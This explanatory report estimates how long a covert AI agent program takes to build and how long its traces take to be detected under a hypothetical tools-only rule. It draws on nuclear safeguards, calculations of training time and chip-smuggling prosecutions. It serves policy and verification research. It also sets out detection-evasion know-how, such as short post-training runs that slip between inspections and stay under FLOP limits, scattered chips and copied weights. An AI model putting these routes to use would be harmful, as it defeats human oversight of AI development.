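# How long signs of a covert AI agent program take to surface, compared with how fast an agent can be built

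## What detection lag is and how to calculate warning time

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions itself, such as running code, visiting websites, sending messages or making purchases, and choosing its next step based on the results. A tool, by contrast, answers a question or performs one bounded task and then stops. A government that fears losing control of agents could adopt a tools-only rule, which would let developers build tools and narrow systems but no general autonomous agents. Its enforcers would have to find developers who secretly break the rule, and find them early enough to stop them.

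In a covert agent program (covert program for short), a developer hides its work on a prohibited or undeclared agent. The work still leaves traces, such as chip orders, building sites, job advertisements and employees who talk. A signal is any trace that an outsider could observe. Detection lag is the time from the activity that leaves the trace to a confirmed finding by analysts. How much a lag matters depends on the program duration, which is the time from the start of a covert program to a deployed, capable agent. A six-month lag is short if the agent takes three years to build, but far too long if it takes four months.

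The search is necessary because the chips, data centres, skilled staff and large models needed to build an agent all have other uses that a tools-only rule permits. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect some actors to see a strategic benefit in violating an AI agreement, and expect attempts to get round a ban on large training runs to be covert. The forum post *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* calls it at least plausible that, if AI systems that automate AI research could produce extremely powerful successors within months, companies would want to do this in secret. The post also lists objections: the developer might need customers' interactions for training, leaks become more likely as more people know, and the energy use would be hard to hide.

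Enforcers want "early and reliable warning signs", according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024). The paper counts a warning as early if it comes before the violator has gained any meaningful advantage from the forbidden work.

### Secret sites and declared laboratories

A developer can hide a covert program at a secret site, meaning a building or a scattered set of chips that the authorities do not know about. The developer can also hide it inside a declared organisation, where the authorities know the address, the chips and the staff, and permitted work provides the cover. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives inspectors a separate task for each case. They detect hidden data centres, and they do "compute accounting", which means checking that the known data centres have no large block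 of computing time that their owners cannot explain. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) makes the same split using the arms control terms completeness (the inspectors know of all the chips) and correctness (the declared chips do what their owners declared).

A secret site needs its own chips, power and cooling, so it tends to show up in trade records, in satellite images or on the electricity grid. A declared laboratory may have bought everything years earlier for lawful reasons. In that case, the remaining signs are internal changes in which projects staff work on and how computing time is used.

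Whether a covert program is harder to detect in a hidden facility or a declared laboratory depends on how much access inspectors have. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that the search for hidden capacity breaks down first as the computing needed for a violation shrinks, because a small facility looks like any other commercial building. Oversight of known chips holds up better, they say, because inspectors monitor each chip individually. But they assume a regime with inspectors on the premises, tamper-proof cameras and, as a last resort, the power to switch a facility off. No such regime exists, and without one the declared laboratory could well be the harder case.

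### The four delays inside a detection lag

It helps to split the lag into four delays, because different measures shorten different ones.

The trace delay is the time between an activity and the appearance of a record or visible mark of it. If a developer orders servers in March and the customs entry appears in May, the trace delay is about two months. An electricity meter registers a load immediately, while a company's annual accounts may appear more than a year after the activity they cover.

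The collection delay lasts until someone looking for violations obtains the record. Much of it comes from the time between scheduled checks. If a satellite photographs a region or an inspector visits a plant every *n* months, a new trace goes uncollected for *n*/2 months on average and *n* months at most.

The recognition delay ends when an analyst realizes that the record matters. An agency can hold a decisive invoice for years before anyone notices it among thousands of similar ones.

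The confirmation delay lasts until analysts have ruled out innocent explanations and established who is responsible. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, describes this kind of process in the 2001 edition of its *Safeguards Glossary*. Inspectors first treat an inconsistency in a plant's records as a "discrepancy" and look for an innocent cause. If they find none, they may conclude that material is missing. In its statistical tests, the agency usually accepts a false alarm probability of at most 5 percent, to limit the number of apparent losses its staff must investigate. Any such standard delays confirmation when the alarm is real. In AI, where most suspicious objects have lawful uses, confirmation may take longer than the other three delays combined, though nobody has shown this with data.

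The total lag is L = L₁ + L₂ + L₃ + L₄, with the terms in the order above. More frequent satellite images reduce only L₂. A tip from an informant can shorten recognition and confirmation for every other signal from the same place, because analysts then know where to look.

### The warning margin

Two more quantities complete the calculation. One is the moment at which the signal arises, since a program may run for months before it does anything visible. The other is the response time, which decision-makers need after a confirmed finding to stop or slow the program. With every term in the same unit and the clock starting when the program starts, the warning margin is

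M = T − s − L − R

where T is the program duration, s the time at which the signal arises, L the detection lag and R the response time. To avoid counting any delay twice, s ends with the activity itself (the order for the servers), and the wait for a record of it belongs to L. A positive M is time to spare. A negative M means that the warning comes too late.

All the numbers in this example are invented. A developer needs 18 months to build and deploy an agent and orders chips in month 4. The order enters trade records after one month, an agency obtains those records two months later, an analyst notices the entry after one more month, and confirmation takes another five. The detection lag L is therefore 1 + 2 + 1 + 5 = 9 months. The government then needs three months to act, so the margin is 18 − 4 − 9 − 3 = 2 months.

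If the developer instead starts with an existing base model (a large model after its first and most expensive training stage), T falls to 10 months while the other numbers stay the same. The margin becomes 10 − 4 − 9 − 3 = −6 months. Analysts confirm their finding in month 13, when the agent has been in use for three months. Now suppose that T is 18 months again and the chip order goes unnoticed, but an employee talks in month 12 and analysts confirm the story within a month. The margin is 18 − 12 − 1 − 3 = 2 months, the same as for the chip order. A late signal that analysts can confirm quickly may be as useful as an early one that takes them most of a year to confirm.

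Analysts need only one signal with a positive margin. In practice every term is a range, so M is too, and analysts have to estimate how likely M is to be positive.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses a similar condition in an economic model of a pause agreed between two AI powers. A country can answer a rival's secret advance only if detecting it and putting a response into effect together take less time than the rival needs to catch up. Chips keep accumulating during the pause (Gan assumes that computing capacity doubles every six months), so a rival that cheats later catches up faster. Its catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.74 months two years in. Gan does not present these scenario inputs and model results as estimates for any real country. In this scenario, a detection lag of eight months would be short enough at the start of the pause but too long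 by the end of the second year, even if the quality of detection stayed the same.

R has perhaps the least research behind it of the four terms. Koopmanschap and Barten, for example, end their analysis at detection and do not specify the response.

### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear inspectors have used this kind of reasoning to set their deadlines for decades. Their aim is the "timely detection" of any diversion of a significant quantity of nuclear material from peaceful uses, and deterrence through the risk of early detection. The agreements left "timely" undefined. An advisory group of technical experts proposed numbers for it in 1977, and the IAEA accepted them as provisional guidelines for planning inspections (Cochran 2005, *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*).

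The central idea is conversion time, the time a state would need to turn a given material into the finished metal components of a nuclear explosive. The IAEA calculates it pessimistically, assuming that all the necessary facilities already exist, that the state has tested its processes with substitute materials, and that the non-nuclear parts of the device are ready. The figure excludes the time for transport to the conversion plant and for final assembly. In its 2001 glossary, the agency defined detection time as the maximum time that may pass between a diversion and its discovery, and said it should roughly match the conversion time. The agency used this rule to set three timeliness goals, which determined how often inspectors visited.

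| Starting material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal (2001) |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, highly enriched uranium or uranium-233 as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Unirradiated compounds and mixtures of these materials | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low enriched uranium; thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The goals applied to states where the IAEA had not yet concluded that undeclared nuclear material and activities were absent. For other states, it could allow more time. The IAEA kept the conversion times unchanged in the 2022 edition, but the chapter on safeguards concepts no longer lists the three goals. The IAEA now defines detection time as an estimate of the time available for detecting a step on the path to a weapon (T − s in the notation above), for instance the time from the diversion to the end of the path.

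Cochran checked the shortest conversion time, 7–10 days, against history by estimating that Los Alamos made the last uranium components of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less in 1945. He therefore found that range reasonable, but he objected to the one-month goal because it is longer than the conversion time it is supposed to match. If T − s is 10 days and inspectors take the full month, M is about −20 days even before any response time is counted. He also objected on the basis of R, arguing that even ten days or a month is far too short for diplomatic pressure to work, or for the IAEA's staff to report to its Board of Governors and the Board to the UN Security Council.

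The pessimistic assumptions weaken this criticism somewhat. A state that has yet to build its facilities needs longer than the table allows. Cochran cites an Oak Ridge study which estimated that building a crude plant to extract plutonium would take four to six months. A detection goal too slow to prevent the first weapon may also still deter a state that fears exposure. Even so, the precedent is less reassuring than it first looks, because the agency with the most experience of timed detection chose deadlines that left no time to respond in its most urgent case.

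### Where the nuclear analogy fails

The method applies to AI better than the numbers do. Conversion times depend on metallurgy and chemistry, so a figure from 1945 could support one still in use sixty years later. The time to build an agent is less stable because it depends on how many chips the developer has, on methods that improve every year, and on whether a suitable base model already exists.

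Parshall's deadline for detecting hidden training depends heavily on the growth rates assumed. He sets it at the length of the longest training run worth starting, since a longer run would lose to one begun later with better hardware and methods. That length is 1/(g_H + g_S + g_I), where the terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware performance per dollar, algorithmic efficiency and spending. Under a treaty that slowed these rates to 6, 50 and 3 percent, the deadline would be about 740 days. At today's yearly growth factors of 1.37, 3 and 3.5, it would be about four and a half months. An inspection system with a one-year lag would meet the deadline only under the treaty rates.

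Software, unlike plutonium, can also be copied. Nuclear inspectors check that all material entering a plant is still there or has left through a recorded exit, and a gap in the accounts is a warning sign. Copying a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) leaves the original in place, so an inventory shows no loss. Copying also makes late detection less useful. Inspectors who arrive after a state has made its first bomb component can still secure the remaining plutonium, but a developer who has already copied an agent elsewhere loses little when the police seize one data centre.

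Chips are the closest equivalent to nuclear material because inspectors can count them. The IAEA used the same significant quantities in 2022 as in 2001, 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, but the number of chips needed for a violation keeps changing. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the computing needed for dangerous capabilities to fall as algorithms improve, so a stock of chips that is harmless this year may be enough for a violation in a few years.

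### Why recorded lags are too short

Researchers have measured few detection lags for covert AI programs, so most lags used in this field are borrowed from nuclear, chemical or criminal cases, or are assumed. Readers may want to check which before relying on one. *Additional research for Plan A* (AI Futures Project, 2026) models covert AI projects under a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China, and reports that team members had different intuitions about them and remain substantially uncertain.

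Borrowed lags are biased low because a program's lag can be recorded only after someone has found the program. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five secret programs begin in the same year and that inspectors would need 2, 4, 6, 12 and 20 years to find them. After ten years, a historian would know of only the first three and calculate an average lag of 4 years, although the average for all five is 8.8. If a sixth program closes down without ever being noticed, it has no lag to include in any average. The known programs were probably also easier to find because they were larger, more careless or unluckier than those that stayed hidden.

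Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds that the strongest nuclear verification systems have had "zero known major failures". But some failures may have gone undetected, and those systems faced at most a few known attempts at serious violations. An earlier IAEA system, built around declared facilities, repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and Iraq came close to a weapon despite inspections. We know about that system's failures because the hidden programs came to light by other means.

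Lag estimates can also be too long if they use the date on which the public learned of a program. Baker notes that inspectors depend on voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies, and an agency may hold a confirmed finding long before it tells anyone. Correcting for this delay is possible only for discovered programs and doesn't reveal undiscovered ones.

### Detecting AI work and detecting an agent

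Most signals open to outsiders are evidence of computing or of AI work in general, and few are evidence of an agent. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for the regular rhythm that repeated training steps leave in a data centre's power use. Their test caught most long training runs within a day, even when the operator tried to hide them. A lag of about a day is very short for detecting that someone is training a model. But training a large model for a permitted, narrow purpose also involves repeated steps, and an analyst cannot tell from the rhythm what the finished model will do.

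Rules based on computing power share this limitation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) aims to forestall AI far beyond human ability. Koopmanschap and Barten list the draft's limits as 10²⁴ FLOP for a training run and 10²³ FLOP for post-training, the later and usually cheaper stage that turns a base model into an assistant or an agent. (A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer.) Under such limits, proving that a run was large enough proves a violation, whatever the run produced. Under a tools-only rule, a very large run may be lawful because it produces a narrow system, while a small run that gives an existing model the abilities of an agent breaks the rule. Scher and Thiergart, whose analysis focuses on pretraining, accept that future agreements may have to cover post-training and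 the running of finished models.

To find out whether a model is an agent, someone has to examine or test it, see it act, or hear from a person who has. Baker and colleagues therefore treat evaluating a model's properties as a separate task from detecting undeclared computing. So every signal has two lags, the time until analysts can confirm AI work and the longer time until they can confirm an agent.

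The choice of which of the two lags to use in the formula depends on where the program is. At a secret site, the shorter lag may be enough if the rules also require developers to declare large computing facilities, because an undeclared facility is then a violation in itself and inspectors can demand entry before they know what runs inside. At a declared laboratory, everyone expects AI work, so confirming it reveals nothing new. Only the longer lag counts there, and without an informant or direct access to the model, it may not end until the agent is already in use.

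## How long it takes to build and deploy a capable agent

The program duration T depends mostly on what the developer already has at the start. A developer with an empty site has to build a data centre, fill it with chips, pretrain a large model and turn it into an agent. A developer that already has the chips can skip the construction, and one with a base model can also skip the pretraining. A developer with a finished model only has to connect it to tools and tell it what to do. By rough estimates, T runs from 15 months to three years for a developer with an empty site, and from a week to a month for one with a finished model.

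T also depends on how capable the agent has to be. In November 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, tested six models on real tasks from its own staff's work. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two on Epoch's capability index, but none met Epoch's standard for an employee. If that standard is the threshold, there is no finished example from which to estimate T. The threshold under a tools-only rule would presumably be much lower, since an agent can break the rule and do damage well before it can do an employee's job. Agents built on freely available models are more useful for estimating T, and their developers have published how long the training took.

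### Turning FLOP into days

The length of a training run follows from four numbers:

days = FLOP ÷ (chips × speed × utilisation × 86,400)

Speed is a chip's rated number of operations per second. Utilisation is the share of that speed that goes into useful training arithmetic, and it is below 100 percent because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* defines an H100-equivalent by the H100's rating for 8-bit arithmetic, 1,979 teraFLOP per second (a teraFLOP is a trillion operations). Parshall uses that speed and assumes 40 percent utilisation. With those figures, 20,000 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁹ useful operations per second, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 6.3 million seconds, or 73 days.

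| Size of run | 16 chips | 1,024 chips | 20,000 chips | 500,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | 91 days | 1.4 days | 2 hours | minutes |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.5 years | 14 days | 18 hours | under 1 hour |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 25 years | 143 days | 7 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 250 years | 3.9 years | 73 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 2,500 years | 39 years | 2 years | 29 days |

Epoch AI projected that about 10 notable models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030.

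The shortest times in the table are unrealistic, since developers cannot split a small run across half a million chips without losing most of the speed. The other times are calculated minimums. A developer who trains with 16-bit numbers gets half the speed, so training would take 146 days instead of 73. (The draft agreement that Parshall works from defines an H100-equivalent by the 16-bit rating, 989 teraFLOP per second, so the term can refer to amounts of computing power that differ by a factor of two.) Breakdowns also add time. According to the training log for Meta's OPT model, engineers could rarely keep 128 machines running for more than a day or two without a failure.

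Training takes even longer on scattered chips. Parshall calculates that a developer would need between 124 and 298 separate units of 16 chips to finish a 10²⁶ FLOP run within two years, depending mainly on how much memory each unit has. He bases his estimate of the losses from splitting the work on a simulator in Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), which separates the raw computation a scattered network performs from the smaller amount that improves the model.

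Epoch AI found that training time has grown by a factor of about 1.4 per year across 38 of the largest language models released since 2020. Extrapolating that trend would put the largest runs at roughly seven and a half months today and 8.6 months around May 2027. Epoch's 90 percent interval for reaching 8.6 months runs from August 2025 to September 2029.

### The longest training run worth starting

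Training time cannot grow indefinitely. Parshall uses the limit on the length of useful runs that Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) derived in *The longest training run* by asking when a developer with a deadline should start.

Suppose that a run has to finish on a fixed date and starts D years before it. Hardware performance per dollar, the efficiency of training methods and the available budget all grow exponentially, at continuous yearly rates that add up to g. Starting D years early means working with resources that are worse by a factor of e^(−gD) than those available on the final date, but it also gives D years of running time. The useful computation is therefore proportional to

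U(D) = D × e^(−gD)

The slope of this curve is e^(−gD) × (1 − gD), which is zero when D = 1/g, so that is the best run length. Any longer run delivers less useful computation by the deadline than a later start would have. A run twice the best length loses 26 percent of the useful computation, and one half the best length loses 18 percent. A developer trying to finish before anyone notices might well accept the 18 percent loss to halve the length of the run.

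The formula uses continuous growth rates, which are the natural logarithms of the yearly growth factors. If methods become three times as efficient each year, their efficiency grows at a continuous rate of ln 3 ≈ 1.10 per year.

| Estimate | Hardware | Methods | Spending | Sum (g) | Longest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sevilla and colleagues | 0.28 | 0.54 | 1.03 | 1.85 | 6.5 months |
| Epoch AI, later update | 0.30 | 1.10 | left out | 1.40 | 8.6 months |
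| Parshall, present rates | 0.31 | 1.10 | 1.25 | 2.67 | 4.5 months |
| Parshall, under a treaty | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.03 | 0.49 | 24 months |

Parshall's two results differ so much because the treaty rates, which he takes from Rahman, remove nearly all the growth in hardware and spending and more than half of the growth in methods. With growth this slow, a developer gains little by waiting to start, so a two-year run makes sense.

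Epoch left spending out of its update because it thinks developers can now add newly bought chips during a run, so a growing budget no longer gives them a reason to wait. In May 2026 Sevilla and colleagues added to the original analysis a case in which developers can do this but must keep the methods they started with. With the 2022 growth rates, the longest run in that case is 10.2 months. The original authors regard the growth of algorithmic efficiency as their largest uncertainty. Their 2022 figure came from computer vision, and later estimates for language models are about twice as high.

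A developer hiding from inspectors may have a fixed stock of chips and no safe way to buy more. Only the methods would then improve, so g is 1.10 at present rates and the longest sensible training run is about 11 months, or about two and a half years with the slower progress assumed under the treaty. By contrast, Sevilla and colleagues expect a developer who rents hardware and needs only a small part of a cloud company's capacity to wait as long as possible and then train briefly on many more chips.

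The forum post *Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”* points out that inspectors who visit data centres periodically might struggle to catch a training run that is fast enough. Visits every few months would probably catch most large pretraining runs in progress, but they could miss post-training, which can be over within a week.

### From a base model to an agent

Most agentic post-training uses reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to repeat the choices it made in the higher-scoring attempts. The coding agent in Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) is a well-documented example.

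The team started with Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), and trained it for six days on 64 H100s, using 4,500 real software problems. For each problem, the agent could run commands, search the code, edit files and submit a solution. It received a reward of 1 if the repaired program passed its tests within five minutes and 0 otherwise. Before training, the model solved 23 percent of the problems in SWE-Bench Verified, a standard set of real software faults. After 200 training steps, it solved 42 percent. When it made 16 attempts at each problem and a separate selection procedure picked one, it solved 59 percent.

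Six days on 64 chips is 9,216 chip-hours. At the same efficiency, 16 chips would need 24 days. Even if all 64 chips had run at their full rated speed throughout, the total would have been 6.6 × 10²² FLOP, below the 10²³ FLOP limit for post-training in the draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues. The agreement would therefore have allowed this run, which nearly doubled a model's score as an agent, even though its limit is one of the strictest anyone has proposed.

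The other documented case is larger and closer to a complete program. In *INTELLECT-3*, Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025) started with the base version of GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Z.ai. They trained it on worked examples of reasoning and conversation, then on examples of tool use, and finally by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming, science, logic, web research and software repair. The agent could take up to 200 turns in the repair tasks. The whole process, including comparison runs to test design choices, took two months on 512 H200 chips, which have the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but more memory.

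The paper gives no scores for the untrained base, so the model's scores before and after training cannot be compared. The nearest substitute is the finished model Z.ai made from the same base. INTELLECT-3 scored 69.3 percent on a programming benchmark, against 61.5 for Z.ai's version, and 88.0 against 82.0 on the 2025 edition of a mathematics contest. On difficult science questions, the scores were close, at 74.4 and 73.3. These are mostly tests of reasoning, so they are a poor measure of how much the model improved at long chains of actions. The reasoning scores were still rising when the team stopped training.

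INTELLECT-3 would have broken the draft limit. Two months on 512 chips comes to about 5 × 10²³ FLOP even assuming 10 percent utilisation, which is probably an underestimate.

Smaller experiments finish faster. In *Beyond Reward Engineering* (2026), which trained models to reason over long documents rather than to act, individual training runs took 14 to 50 hours on 16 or 32 H100 GPUs. Researchers with that little hardware can try a new idea every couple of days.

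Published run times leave out much of the work. DeepSWE's six days cover only the run that worked. The team also tried first training the model on examples from Anthropic's Claude models, but saw no improvement after 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. Two other collections of training tasks helped only a little. Both teams also had to build systems that could give each of thousands of simultaneous attempts its own isolated copy of a computer, and early versions of the DeepSWE system crashed under the load. A developer starting now would have less of this work to do, because both teams published their software, training tasks and recipes.

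A large laboratory has its own base model, and others can download one. Lohn (2026) reports in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* that Chinese companies now lead in open models, though Chinese models in general have tended to be about half a year behind the American leaders. Lohn also describes China's incentives to steal model weights, and notes that Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic have all accused China of distillation, which means training copies on the outputs of their models. A successful theft of weights saves the thief the entire pretraining stage, but nobody has published how long such a theft takes from start to finish.

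### Why reinforcement learning leaves chips idle

The assumed utilisation of 40 percent suits pretraining, in which every chip processes large blocks of existing text at once. Reinforcement learning is usually less efficient because the model first has to produce the material it learns from. It generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's weights from memory again, which leaves its arithmetic units idle much of the time.

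Senghaas and colleagues ran their reinforcement learning on 60 machines with eight chips each, using 44 to generate attempts and 16 to update the model.

Chips wait even longer when attempts vary in length. One attempt at a software repair may end after a few turns and another after 200. If the system has to collect every attempt in a batch before it updates the model, most chips stand idle until the slowest attempt finishes. Agents also wait for work done outside the chips, such as running a program's tests. DeepSWE's training allowed up to five minutes for the tests and 20 minutes for generating an attempt.

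Senghaas and colleagues recovered much of the lost time by starting a new attempt as soon as an old one ended, and by loading updated weights into the generating machines while attempts were still running. A single attempt may therefore span several versions of the model, and the system discards any that spans more than eight. Each training step took about 1,500 seconds with this method, so 100 steps took 42 hours. A step took more than twice as long without it.

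Neither team reports its overall utilisation. At 10 percent instead of 40, a post-training run of 10²³ FLOP would take about a year instead of 91 days on 16 chips, and almost six days instead of 1.4 on 1,024 chips. The difference matters a great deal to someone with a single cabinet of servers but hardly at all to a company with a thousand chips.

### Tools and instructions for a finished model

A finished model becomes an agent when someone writes a scaffold, a program that sends the model a goal, carries out the action it selects, returns the result and repeats until the model signals that the task is done. The basic loop is short, and several versions are free to download.

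Before DeepSWE's training began, Qwen3-32B solved 23 percent of the problems with only the scaffold and its four tools. That is more than half of DeepSWE's final score of 42 percent.

Lohn describes a more serious case, in which a Chinese attacker combined about twenty AI models, each with its own role, to attack real victims. The models came from Anthropic. The attack techniques were old, but the system could try many of them. Lohn does not say how long the attacker took to assemble the system.

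Nobody in this field seems to have measured how long it takes to turn a finished model into a working agent. We assume it takes a week to a month, with most of that time spent testing the agent and connecting it to the accounts and systems it needs. A crude version could be running within a day. If the agent has to work reliably for weeks without help, no amount of scaffolding may be enough, and the model may need more training.

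### Adding up the stages

The following durations are in months. The pretraining figures range from the 73 days calculated for 10²⁶ FLOP on 20,000 chips to the 8.6 months that Epoch gives as the longest sensible training run. The post-training figures range from six days for DeepSWE to two months for INTELLECT-3. The other figures are assumptions, including construction time, which varies widely between projects.

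| Stage | Empty site | Chips already held | Base model already held | Finished model already held | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site, building, power and chips | 12–24 | – | – | – | assumed |
| Data, practice tasks and software | during construction | 1–3 | 0.5–3 | – | assumed |
| Pretraining | 2.4–8.6 | 2.4–8.6 | – | – | calculated |
| Post-training | 0.2–2 | 0.2–2 | 0.2–2 | – | measured |
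| Tools, testing and deployment | 0.25–1 | 0.25–1 | 0.25–1 | 0.25–1 | assumed |
| **Total** | **15–36** | **4–15** | **1–6** | **0.25–1** | |

The totals assume that a competent team works through the stages in order without repeating any. A failed pretraining run could add months. Secrecy probably adds time too, because a covert team is smaller and cannot ask outsiders for help, but nobody has measured how much. Overlapping stages can save time. A laboratory can build its practice tasks while pretraining runs and test its tools on an older model.

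A developer who already has a base model as well as chips saves another three to nine months. The base model removes the need for the 20,000 chips and the months of pretraining, both of which leave more traces than any later step. A government that adopts a tools-only rule after capable open-weight models are in circulation therefore has to plan for a T of one to six months, whatever it does about new data centres.

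### How fast the starting points improve

These durations are all for a fixed level of ability, and reaching that level takes less computation every year. If training methods keep tripling in efficiency each year, as Epoch AI estimates, a result that now takes 73 days on 20,000 chips will take about 24 days on the same chips next year and eight days the year after. Epoch's interval for the yearly gain runs from twofold to sixfold, which puts next year's figure between 12 and 37 days. With the 50 percent yearly gain assumed under the treaty, the 73 days would fall only to 49 and then 32.

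The best available model is improving too. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tracks this progress by time horizon, which is the length of the tasks a model can complete at a given success rate (usually 50%), measured by how long a skilled person would need. In METR's original data, the best models' time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, or grew roughly 3.3-fold per year (METR, 2026). The revised estimates of January 2026 point to faster growth since 2024, perhaps close to tenfold per year.

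These estimates are least reliable for long tasks, which matter most here. METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest. It says its confidence intervals are still very wide.

Together, Lohn's half-year gap and the trend in time horizons suggest that a covert program that starts with a free, downloaded model is behind the frontier, but not far behind. If time horizons double every seven months, a model that is six months behind can handle tasks a little over half as long as the frontier model can. If they grow tenfold per year, it can handle tasks about a third as long.

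Computing capacity is growing at a similar speed. Epoch AI reports that the capacity of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A declared company that hid an agent project among its permitted work would need a smaller share of its chips for it each year.

### How far a shortage of chips slows a covert program

A covert developer would have difficulty surpassing existing models, despite its apparent advantages so far. Surpassing them takes research, which requires a lot of computing power, and a hidden project has little of it.

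*AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, is the most detailed attempt to put numbers on this. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The group calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction. At the start of 2029 in the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents, roughly half of them used for AI research and development. A covert project has about 500,000, or 0.25 percent of the world total.

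The 200 million figure and the covert share are both assumptions. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, written for an earlier scenario, projected growth of 2.25 times per year to a total of 100 million by the end of 2027, and the 200 million fits that trend. The covert share is much harder to check. A reader commenting on a related post on AI Futures Project's *Plan A* quotes the group's estimate that China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing without leaving unambiguous evidence, with a median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents. A reply adds that this median does not yet account for later detection.

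Half a million chips would still give the assumed covert project almost a third of the computing capacity of OpenAI, one of the largest AI developers in 2026. Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's capacity at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. By the calculation above, the project could complete a 10²⁷ FLOP run in a month.

An "intelligence explosion" is a period in which AI systems do most AI research and each generation speeds up work on the next. The AI Futures Project estimates that a tenfold cut in computing makes it about six times slower, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8. Forethought's critique, *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, takes the slowdown to be about fivefold for each tenfold cut, so a hundredfold difference in computing changes the speed by a factor of 25.

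Why sixfold and not tenfold? In the model behind the estimate, a project with a tenth of the hardware can partly make up for it with more efficient software. Call the slowdown N. To reach the same level of ability while moving N times more slowly on a tenth of the hardware, the smaller project needs software that is 10/N times as efficient. Two things hold it back. With fewer chips it can run fewer experiments, which reduces its research effort by a factor of 10^a. And because its software is already more efficient, each further improvement is harder to find, which slows it by another factor of (10/N)^b. Together these give

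N = 10^a × (10/N)^b, and therefore N = 10^((a+b)/(1+b))

If further improvements never get harder (b = 0), only the loss of experiments slows progress, and N is 10^a. If they get harder very quickly, better software doesn't help, and N approaches 10. The illustrative values a = 0.6 and b = 0.8 give a slowdown of 6.

There is little evidence for these inputs. The modellers polled AI researchers to estimate how strongly research depends on experiments, then ran simulations over a range of plausible values. Most of the spread in the result comes from uncertainty about how fast software is improving now. The sixfold figure comes from a model, because no one has observed a leading laboratory losing nine tenths of its chips. It may also be too low, because the model treats progress as one continuous training run. A real project sometimes has to restart from scratch, which takes a small project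 longer than a large one.

The main objection is that a shortage of chips would hardly slow a covert project if learning methods became efficient enough. One commenter on *AI 2040* expects researchers to find and publish a method that produces superhuman ability on modest hardware. Another replies that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of computing, and that a small project could make little use of that progress. The AI Futures Project lists as an open question how much software progress would slow if nobody could run very large experiments.

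Even if the sixfold estimate is right, it applies only to a developer trying to go beyond what already exists. If a leading laboratory needed a year for some advance in AI-driven research, a covert one with a tenth of the computing would need about six years (between 3.5 and 8). Reproducing a kind of agent that others have already built can take far less computing. DeepSWE's final training run, for example, took six days on 64 chips, which is as many chip-hours as 500,000 chips supply in about a minute.

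## Purchases of chips and computing services

A covert program that starts with an empty site has to order its chips months before it can train anything, so the order is one of the earliest signs of the program.

Most of the evidence on how long chip purchases can stay hidden comes from export control. Since October 2022, the United States has required a licence to export the most powerful AI chips to China. Between August 2025 and October 2026, prosecutors announced at least six cases against people accused of evading this rule. The accused allegedly hid what they were buying, much as a covert developer would, so the time it took for the smuggling to surface can be used to estimate the delay for agent programs. At least one defendant has pleaded guilty, but most of the details are allegations that no court had ruled on when prosecutors published them.

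### From the order to the server room

The supplier is the first outsider to see anything. It records an order the same day, along with the buyer's statement of who will use the chips. The Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*, a press release from March 2026, describes an order that failed at this stage. In October 2023 a man claiming to act for a Thai company ordered 750 servers for about $170 million from a California hardware firm and certified that they were not going to China. In January 2024 he paid more than $20 million and asked the firm to add two partners to the emails. The firm replied that one partner's company was in China, and that it was "odd" to see nobody from the Thai company on the list. In early February the chipmaker tried to verify the Thai customer and could not. The sale fell through, as did a second attempt in April.

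The suppliers had reason to be suspicious three to four months after the order, before any chips had moved. Lucas (2026), in *'Do Not Mention China'*, reports that, according to the criminal complaint, Nvidia and the server maker Supermicro tipped off federal agents. Without such a tip, a government cannot see a private company's orders.

Banks see the payment about as quickly as the supplier sees the order. In the Justice Department's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint*, the payments are a large part of the evidence against ALX Solutions, a small California company that allegedly exported chips to China from October 2022 to July 2025. Its export records listed freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia as recipients, but none of them paid ALX. The money came from companies in Hong Kong and China, including $1 million in January 2024, 19 months before the arrests. Neither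 the export records nor the payments proved much alone, so somebody had to compare them.

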